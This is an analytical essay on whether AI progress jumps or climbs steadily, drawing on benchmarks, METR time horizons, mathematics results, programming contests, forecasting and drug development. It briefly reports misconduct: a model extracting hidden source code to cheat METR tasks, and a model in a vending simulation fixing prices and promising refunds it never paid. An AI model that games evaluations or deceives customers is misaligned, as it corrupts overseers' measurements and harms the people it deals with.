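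These samples also consist of language models, so they leave out AlphaFold and Stockfish, which would score nothing on most of the tests. The general factor describes how general-purpose models differ from one another. It can't show that superhuman ability in biology or chess requires general ability, and AlphaFold and Stockfish are evidence that it doesn't.

### What a shared factor implies for a threshold

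Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark results. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on them all. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for the work on each ability.

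A threshold of general ability is much more plausible in the deep world, where one ability governs the rest. A breakthrough in that ability could make AI superhuman in many fields at about the same time, including some nobody had trained it for. In the contingent world, progress could still be fast, but each field would reach superhuman level only after somebody had done the work for that field. A developer with enough money might do the work for all fields at once, and the result would look general from outside. If investment stopped, progress would slow in every field.

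Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world. After removing the general factor, it found a weaker pattern that it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models had the most of it. Models with this pattern were unusually good at acting on a computer over many steps and less good at vision and advanced mathematics, roughly as one would expect from Anthropic's priorities. The pattern was only borderline significant. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that training might also improve other abilities. Epoch AI suggests checking whether models' scores on a very unusual new test follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what the models have seen in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

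AI models' abilities could be extremely jagged even if a single general factor explained all the differences among the models. Suppose three models score 90, 92 and 94 on a test where people average 50, and 10, 12 and 14 on another where people average 80. The scores correlate perfectly, so one number ranks the models without error, but all three are far above people on the first test and far below them on the second. A general factor describes differences among the models in the sample, and people may have no consistent place on it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the human average in mathematics and below it on visual puzzles, and giving the model one overall score and people another can't reproduce both results. Without a consistent place for people, the scale can't show when AI passes human level.

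A factor also does not show whether ability will jump. Epoch AI says a value on its Capabilities Index is abstract by itself, so it fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that converts a model's index value into an expected score. Where the curve is steep, a small rise in the index brings a large gain on that benchmark. The steep part comes at higher index values for harder benchmarks, so a steady rise in general capability can produce a sudden advance in one field and, years later, in another.

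## Whether AI capabilities jump or climb steadily

A capability threshold is a break in a trend, so the evidence for one has to come from records of how machines have improved. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* collected such records for technology in general and measured each sudden advance by how many years it would have taken at the previous rate. If the record for the longest ship had been rising by a metre a year and a new ship beat it by 120 metres, that would be 120 years of progress. The investigation classes an advance of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large.

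*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, of which 20 had at least one advance equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had a large one. Among the events that clearly departed from the earlier trend, ten contributed more than a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons, and another five contributed between ten and a hundred years. Large jumps happen, but these figures overstate how common they are, because AI Impacts chose trends for the study that it already suspected of containing jumps. It treats the result as a loose upper bound.

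Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also works poorly for AI, because the same advance counts for fewer years when earlier progress was fast. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has lately doubled about every four months. At that rate, ten years of progress would multiply that length by about a billion. A sudden advance worth two years of progress would take AI from one-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks, but it would not count as even a moderate jump.

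### How long machines took to pass people

In his 2014 book, Bostrom gives a reason to expect a jump near human level. The brains of a dull person and a genius are almost the same, so a machine that improves steadily might pass from one level to the other very quickly. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, examined how long machines took to cross the human range in chess, and companion studies did the same for Go (2020), image classification (2020) and other games.

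| Task | Range of human ability | Years AI took to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 49 |
| Draughts | beginner to superhuman | over 30 |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 20 |
| Labelling ImageNet photographs | untrained to trained person | 3 |

In the games, the range of human ability was far too wide for programs to cross quickly. Human level wasn't a natural stopping point either, since chess programs were still improving 11 years after they became superhuman. In image classification, programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person. They then reached the level of a trained person faster than they had crossed the human range in the games, perhaps because a trained person differs from an untrained one only by some practice with the categories.

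All of these are narrow systems, and general-purpose models have moved through some ranges of human ability much faster. Mathematics was one of ChatGPT's weak subjects in 2023, and AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Two years is still a climb rather than a jump, but it gives people far less time to react than they had with chess.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

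The best-known claim that language models' abilities jump comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance.

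Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the scoring, which on most of the tasks gave no credit for nearly right answers. When they scored the arithmetic of the early language model GPT-3 by how close each answer came to the correct one, performance rose smoothly with model size.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance *p* of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The model's chance of success is then *p*¹⁰.

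| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model completes each with probability *p*, so its chance of completing the whole task is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the model's score rises from 80 to 99 percent on a test that gives partial credit, but from 11 to 90 percent on one that requires all ten steps. The slope of *p*¹⁰ is 10*p*⁹, so raising *p* by one percentage point adds only 0.02 points to the chance of completing the task when *p* is 0.5, but about 6 points when *p* is 0.95. A model can therefore improve for years with hardly any effect on an all-or-nothing test and then seem to acquire the ability suddenly, even though measurements of the individual steps would have made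 the rise predictable.

### Jumps during training

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that gentler scoring smooths away some jumps but not others. One reason some jumps remain is chance. Training starts from random numbers, which a "seed" determines, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that models of the same size can end up in two separate groups depending on the seed. They saw this in multiple-choice questions, grammar, and artificial tasks with longer inputs than the model had trained on. The two groups appeared even when they used a continuous measure of error.

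Suppose every model scores either 5 or 95 on some test, and models of the same size differ only in their random seed. If two seeds in ten lead to a 95 at one size and eight in ten do at a larger size, the average score rises from 23 to 77. The chance of scoring 95 can grow gradually with size, even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. If a company trains only one very large model, its result may look like a jump that nobody could have forecast, but a second run might have given a different outcome.

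*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies how abilities appear during training in Pythia, a family of small open language models. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. An ability appears abruptly when the model learns which earlier words to attend to for that task, and the timing varies with the seed. Meanwhile, the model's overall error in predicting text falls smoothly.

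These jumps in ability are real, but they occurred in single skills and in very small models. By the unofficial estimate of its size, GPT-4 is more than 4,000 times as large as the largest of these models. The jumps are also weak evidence for a general threshold, because if a hundred skills each appear suddenly but at different times, average ability rises one percentage point at a time. A general threshold would require many skills to depend on the same missing piece.

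A total score can also hide progress. The survey describes tasks where larger models at first do better on easy questions but worse on hard ones, so the total barely changes. When performance on the hard questions recovers, the total can rise quickly, even though the models had been changing all along.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the most widely used measure of progress over several years. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

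GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take people. Models usually finish them several times faster. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the horizon does not mean that it had an even chance at every task of that length.

In January 2026, after revising its set of tasks, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the long run, but every 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). These rates equal about 3.6-fold and sevenfold growth a year. Part of the apparent acceleration came from the revision, because the old tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023.

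Much more reinforcement learning and several training runs far bigger than GPT-4's did not produce a very large jump in AI capabilities in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but progress that year was perhaps only 50 percent faster than the historical rate.

The closest thing to a jump came in February 2026. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March Cotra thought this was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). However, METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is consistent with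 anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold increase. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI.

The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating also makes the measurements less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

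The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. An error that doubled every horizon, for example, would leave the ratio between one model's horizon and the next unchanged, so the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time could be wrong if METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, but outsiders can't check this without more data.

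Even an accurate time horizon can make steady progress look sudden. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in task length. He found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability could have raised a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes.

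### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids some of these problems because harder tests can replace those that models have mastered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra, with which OpenAI announced the "AGI era", looks like the next step on the trend rather than a jump, whatever definition of AGI it may have met. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, so the index rose by a little more than a point a month up to GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Astra added four points in just over two months, which puts it one or two months ahead of that pace. The uncertainty in Gemini 3 Pro's score alone is nearly seven points wide.

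However, the trend itself has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the next six months. The comparison covers the index, METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

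On every measure except WeirdML, two straight lines predicted progress best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for those that don't. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This is the best evidence of a break in AI's general progress, and the break came from a new way of training and using models. But it did not make AI superhuman at everything, and several curves that accelerate without a break predicted progress nearly as well. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up. This may be because the test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, but Epoch AI also had only a year of data from before reasoning models.

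The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 for the index, which then grew 90 percent faster, and to October 2024 for METR's horizon, which then grew 40 percent faster. April was several months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

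There may since have been another change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal version of the index and found progress roughly twice as fast since October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR argues that a single jump can't explain the data. But dprkay (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew the graph, thinks a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models would fit the data well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast. A larger model causes a jump only once, while a faster rate keeps adding to the lead, so the two readings lead to quite different forecasts. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

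### When a small gain makes AI useful

An AI's usefulness can jump even when its ability improves steadily. Suppose the ten-step task takes a person ten hours. Checking the AI's attempt takes two hours, and if the attempt is wrong, the person has to do the whole task anyway. On average, the AI saves 10*P* − 2 hours, where *P* is its chance of completing the task. At 80 percent reliability per step, using it wastes almost an hour. At 90 percent it saves an hour and a half, and at 99 percent about seven hours. At about 85 percent, a sensible employer switches from never using the AI to always using it. If it later becomes so reliable that nobody needs to check its work, the task no longer needs a person.

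The Schaeffer result is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Partial credit is the right way to see whether ability is rising smoothly, but people who use AI, including criminals, usually want the whole task done. However, the reliability they need depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it is to check for one. A first draft requires less reliability than a bank's software, so AI would become reliable enough for different jobs at different times. This would produce many separate thresholds for impact, unless one improvement raised reliability in nearly all jobs.

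High test scores don't guarantee that a model has passed the practical level. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models some of Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index. A METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds tasks that need more judgment. One required models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of a year ago were "clearly below" it. If that improvement continues, a modest further gain could turn unwanted work into work that METR uses every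 day.

### What a smooth trend leaves open

A record of smooth progress is good evidence against the idea that every large increase in computing power risks a leap to superintelligence. It is weaker evidence against rare jumps. If each new model had an 11 percent chance of making a large jump, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 25 successive models. At those odds, at least one of the next ten models would probably jump. This calculation assumes that every model has the same, independent chance of jumping, and a new training method could make past models an even less reliable guide.

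As in the uranium example, the trend also doesn't show which point on it matters. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to forecast when AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers. They write that it is unclear what time horizon this would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, which leads to vastly different dates.

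The records may also become less useful for detecting a jump when one would matter most. If a new model raised the horizon from 20 hours to 2,000, METR's January 2026 tasks could show only that it had solved nearly all of them. A test that could measure the new horizon would require people to spend about a year of working time on each task. Developers and governments would probably learn of such a jump from what the model did in use before anyone could measure it.

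## Mathematics, software and planning: narrow or general systems

Rising performance alone doesn't show whether narrow systems or general-purpose models are responsible. Mathematics allows a fairly direct comparison, because specialised systems attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and general models attempted it a year later.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.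 The two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and reached the gold-medal score. They worked in ordinary English and within the time limit. A member of OpenAI's team told Scientific American that everything the team did for the contest also had to help with building AGI and better models for users.

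AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had earned perfect scores at that year's Olympiad. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants did too. AI has therefore matched the best pupils, but a contest with a maximum score can't show whether it is better than they are.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Research problems have no such ceiling, and AI's record on them was still poor in February 2026. For First Proof, eleven mathematicians set ten research-level problems and allowed a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

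Three months later an OpenAI model solved a famous problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Given *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős found that a carefully spaced square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+*δ*) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014.

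The method is evidence that breadth is useful. Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more differences of length one. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools well but were surprised that they had anything to do with points on a plane. A system trained only on discrete geometry would probably not have had them.

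The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came in September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its researchers used the agents. Each agent was a copy of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages with others in its group. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, the same question for a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them this result, and used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

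If all 10,000 agents had run the whole time, they would have done about a century of continuous work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". People chose the problem, divided up the approaches and noticed which one was promising. They began because of a rumour about work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had spent almost a year on related problems with AI tools, including OpenAI's. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI denying that it saw their work but admitting that data derived from their use of its products might have helped to improve its models.

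The next release needed much less help. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. For comparison, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a well-known list of Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months to August 2025, or five to six a month, though people had solved some of them years earlier.

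OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The company describes 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 percent of all the problems the model tried. By October 10 it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Open problems also favor machines in a comparison with people, because people have by definition solved none of them, and few people may have tried some of them. But the solved problems include 90 from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics.

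The Riemann hypothesis, which is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, says that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a particular strip of the complex plane are on the strip's centre line. One October paper showed that there are no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis in November with the company's Claude models.

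So AI is now superhuman at proving some kinds of theorem, but it is less clear that it is superhuman at mathematics as a whole. In The Washington Post (2026), the mathematician Lauren Williams said AI had not yet mastered choosing interesting questions, and people chose the problems in the cases above. The practical effects have also been small so far. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results but expected some eventually. Practical effects may come sooner in cryptography, where a proof can bear on the security of systems in use.

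### How general the mathematical models were

Companies have disclosed different amounts about the models behind these results.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Model | What is known about its generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit-distance problem | internal OpenAI model | OpenAI calls it general-purpose and says it had no special training for mathematics |
| August | ten open problems | early version of GPT-6 Astra | Astra is now a general product |
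| September | Navier–Stokes | internal model stronger than Astra | OpenAI mentions high scores on benchmarks "including mathematics" |
| October | 372 open problems | unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI has not described its training |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic's Claude models | Claude is a family of general products |

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects to OpenAI's secrecy about its October model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) says the model could be a real step toward AGI, or a clever combination of Lean and artificial training data that would be useless outside mathematics. OpenAI's announcement did not give outsiders enough information to tell which.

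That is a fair description of the October release, but other results in the table make a purely mathematical system less likely. The May model was a language model trained for general reasoning, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it that way. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that the ten August solutions cost only about $2,000 in total to find. They came from a version of a model that people now use for many other things. General models can evidently do research mathematics without an enormous search.

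A general-purpose model can still be strong at mathematics because it was trained on a great deal of it. In its statement about the May model, OpenAI ruled out a system built only for mathematics but didn't say how much of the training consisted of mathematical problems. The result therefore fits both of Epoch AI's possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent", and can't show whether other fields will soon follow.

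### Why checkable answers speed progress

A model that is usually wrong can still produce right answers if a reliable checker filters its output. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63 percent for 1,000 attempts and over 99 percent for 5,000. A perfect checker lets the developer discard the failures. Otherwise, the developer has to find a correct proof among thousands of wrong ones, which may be as hard as writing one.

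The checker has to be extremely good because only about five in 5,000 attempts will produce a correct proof. A checker that wrongly accepts one bad proof in a hundred will also pass about 50 bad ones, so fewer than a tenth of the proofs it accepts will be correct. Lean is valuable because it practically never makes this kind of mistake. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months, but independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm within a day that every step was valid.

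People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. This check is easy for the October paper on the zeta function, because the statement is nine lines long. Leech and colleagues wrote four days later that nobody had yet done this check for the other formal proofs in that release.

The same check helps with reinforcement learning, because an automatic checker can score millions of attempts without a person reading them. The model learns from the five correct proofs among 5,000 attempts, so it produces more correct proofs in the next round. Scoring a business decision or the tastefulness of a design takes expert time or years of waiting. This fits Reed's argument that fields where AI can't practice this way will fall behind.

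### Software

Programs can also be run and tested. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares a specialised model with general ones. OpenAI trained o1, a general reasoning model, further for programming contests and designed a strategy for it by hand. The tuned model, o1-ioi, wrote thousands of candidate programs for each problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and chose up to 50 to submit. Codeforces, a programming contest website, rates players much as chess does.

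| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1, general | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, tuned for contests | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi with the hand-designed strategy | 2,214 |
| o3, the next general model | 2,724 |

The specialised model, o1-ioi, scored 541 points above o1, but the next general model, o3, scored 1,051 points above o1. On the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi performed about as well as the median contestant, and o3 later reached a gold-medal score. o3 didn't use the engineers' strategy. It had learned, for example, to write a slow but simple program and use it to check a faster one.

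The comparison somewhat favors o3, which was newer and trained with much more reinforcement learning. A version of o3 tuned for contests might have done even better. Still, a specialist's lead can apparently last less than one generation of models, which gives developers little reason to build specialists.

AI became superhuman in programming contests in September 2025. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI used general reasoning models and said it had not trained any of them for the event. No narrow system had reached that level before.

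Contest problems are short, but general models also do some long programming jobs much faster than people. Claude translated a 500,000-line program in under two weeks with only one engineer supervising, as Jarred Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The engineer who led the work estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. By that estimate, the work went three to seven times as fast, with fewer people.

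A software rewrite is unusually easy to check because engineers can give the old and new programs the same input and compare the outputs. They have no such comparison when deciding what software to build or judging whether a design will cause trouble in three years. This may partly explain why no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees in Hong's trial.

### Forecasting

Real-world planning is harder to measure than programming, and the best evidence covers only parts of it, such as predicting what will happen. According to AFP, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and no AI had won this forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines, before.

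A separate test compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots. This is harder for the bots than beating individuals, because the errors of ten people partly cancel out. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The scoring is logarithmic. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 22 percent higher than the bots did, while a 0.26-point lead means about a quarter of one percent higher. AI is therefore about level with the best human forecasters rather than clearly superhuman.

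Most of these bots are general-purpose models inside specialised software that searches for news and averages several predictions. The model supplies the knowledge of elections, wars and prices. I would not call such a bot narrow in the way Stockfish is, because a developer could replace the specialised software in a few days.

A forecaster answers a question that somebody else wrote, and the answer has almost no effect on the outcome. Planning is different because a general or a chief executive has to think of the options and predict how rivals will respond to each.

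### Strategy games and simulated businesses

Narrow programs are strongest in strategy games, which include rivals. Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, which can be set up in about 10^33 ways. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learned by playing against itself and became far better than the top human players. Training it cost only a few thousand dollars.

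Diplomacy is closer to politics than Stratego is, because seven players negotiate in private and can break their promises. In 2022 Meta's Cicero combined a language model with a program that predicted what the other players would do. It played 40 games online and finished in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than one game. This was very good but not superhuman, and Cicero could only play Diplomacy. Both games also have fixed rules and a clear winner. Unlike a game of Stratego, which a program can play against itself millions of times, a trade negotiation between two governments can't be replayed.

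Business simulations test whether a general model can pursue a goal for a long time. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine, which involves ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, against about $840 for the one person who tried. But it was unreliable. In one run it misread its delivery dates, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

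Running a real shop was harder than the simulation. In 2025 Anthropic let a newer Claude model run a small shop in its office, and the shop lost money. Staff talked the model into giving discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. So a model can beat a person in the simulation while a newer one fails at a similar job with real customers, who look for weaknesses that the simulation doesn't test.

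Later models earned more. A second version of the simulation lasts a year, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000. Andon Labs, which runs the test, estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. Some of the model's profit came from fixing prices with competitors and promising refunds it never paid. In a real business, those choices could lead to lawsuits and lost customers, so even the $8,000 probably overstates how well the model planned.

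### Which kind of system leads

Chess is the clearest case in which a narrow program remains ahead of general models. When OpenAI's o3 won a tournament between general-purpose models in August 2025, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen put its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. The chess engine Stockfish is rated above 3,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 2,300 points lower is expected to score about one point in 560,000 games. General models have improved since then, but they could not plausibly close a gap that size in a year without special training.

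| Task | First AI to match or beat the best people | Kind of system | Kind that leads now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue, 1997 | narrow | narrow |
| Go | AlphaGo, 2016 | narrow | narrow |
| Stratego | Sokota and colleagues' program, 2025 | narrow | narrow |
| Programming contests | OpenAI's ICPC system, 2025 | general | general |
| Prominent open mathematical problems | OpenAI's unit-distance model, 2026 | general | general, as far as is known |
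| Forecasting | Metaculus bots, 2026 | general, with added software | about level with professionals |
| Diplomacy with negotiation | none by 2022 | – | – |
| Running a business | none | – | – |

The three counterexamples to the idea that general models overtake narrow ones are all board games. This is probably because a program can play unlimited practice games against itself, each with a clear result, and knowledge of anything else doesn't help. Mathematical proofs can also be checked exactly, but a proof may need an idea from a distant branch of mathematics, and software and forecasting draw on knowledge of nearly everything.

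There is also little economic reason to build a general model that plays chess well by itself, because it can run Stockfish. A model with that tool would beat any person, though it would be odd to call the skill its own. For someone worried about what AI can do, the combination of model and tools matters most, and this favours the general model, which can use every narrow program its owner gives it.

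"Narrow first" therefore describes games well, but not mathematics and programming. Specialised systems led in those two fields for a while, but had not become superhuman at either contest when general models overtook them. The best description of the whole record is a general model with superhuman peaks, mostly where a computer can check the answer. Forecasting is a partial exception, since its answers take months to arrive. Models reached these peaks without being better than people at everything, and the same generation that settled century-old problems in mathematics still fell short at ordinary office work.

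## Biomedical research and robotics

In medicine and robotics, AI could gain new abilities years before those abilities have practical effects. A computer can check a long mathematical proof within a day, but doctors have to give a medicine to patients and wait to find out whether it works, and a robot that loads a dishwasher has to pick up real plates.

### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein that researchers think contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, refine the molecule, and test it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials check its safety in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials test for a benefit in a hundred or so patients, and phase 3 trials test for the same benefit in hundreds or thousands before a regulator reviews the results.

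The times before phase 1 in this table are estimates from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010). The rest are averages from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association.

| Step | Typical time | Drugs that pass | AI's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | varies | – | helpful, but hard to judge before phase 2 |
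| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | – | superhuman at predicting protein shapes, helpful in design |
| Final laboratory and animal tests | 1 year | – | unproven |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | promising |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | unproven |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | unproven |
| Review by the regulator | 1.3 years | 91% | unproven |

Only about 8 percent of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. If AI did all the work before phase 1 instantly but changed nothing else, a successful drug would take 10.5 years instead of 16.

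AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps with the early steps of drug development. In a 2020 contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, its typical error was about the width of an atom. No person can do this by thought alone, and measuring a single shape can take months or years. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. A chemist can use a predicted shape to design a molecule that binds to the protein, but the shape doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

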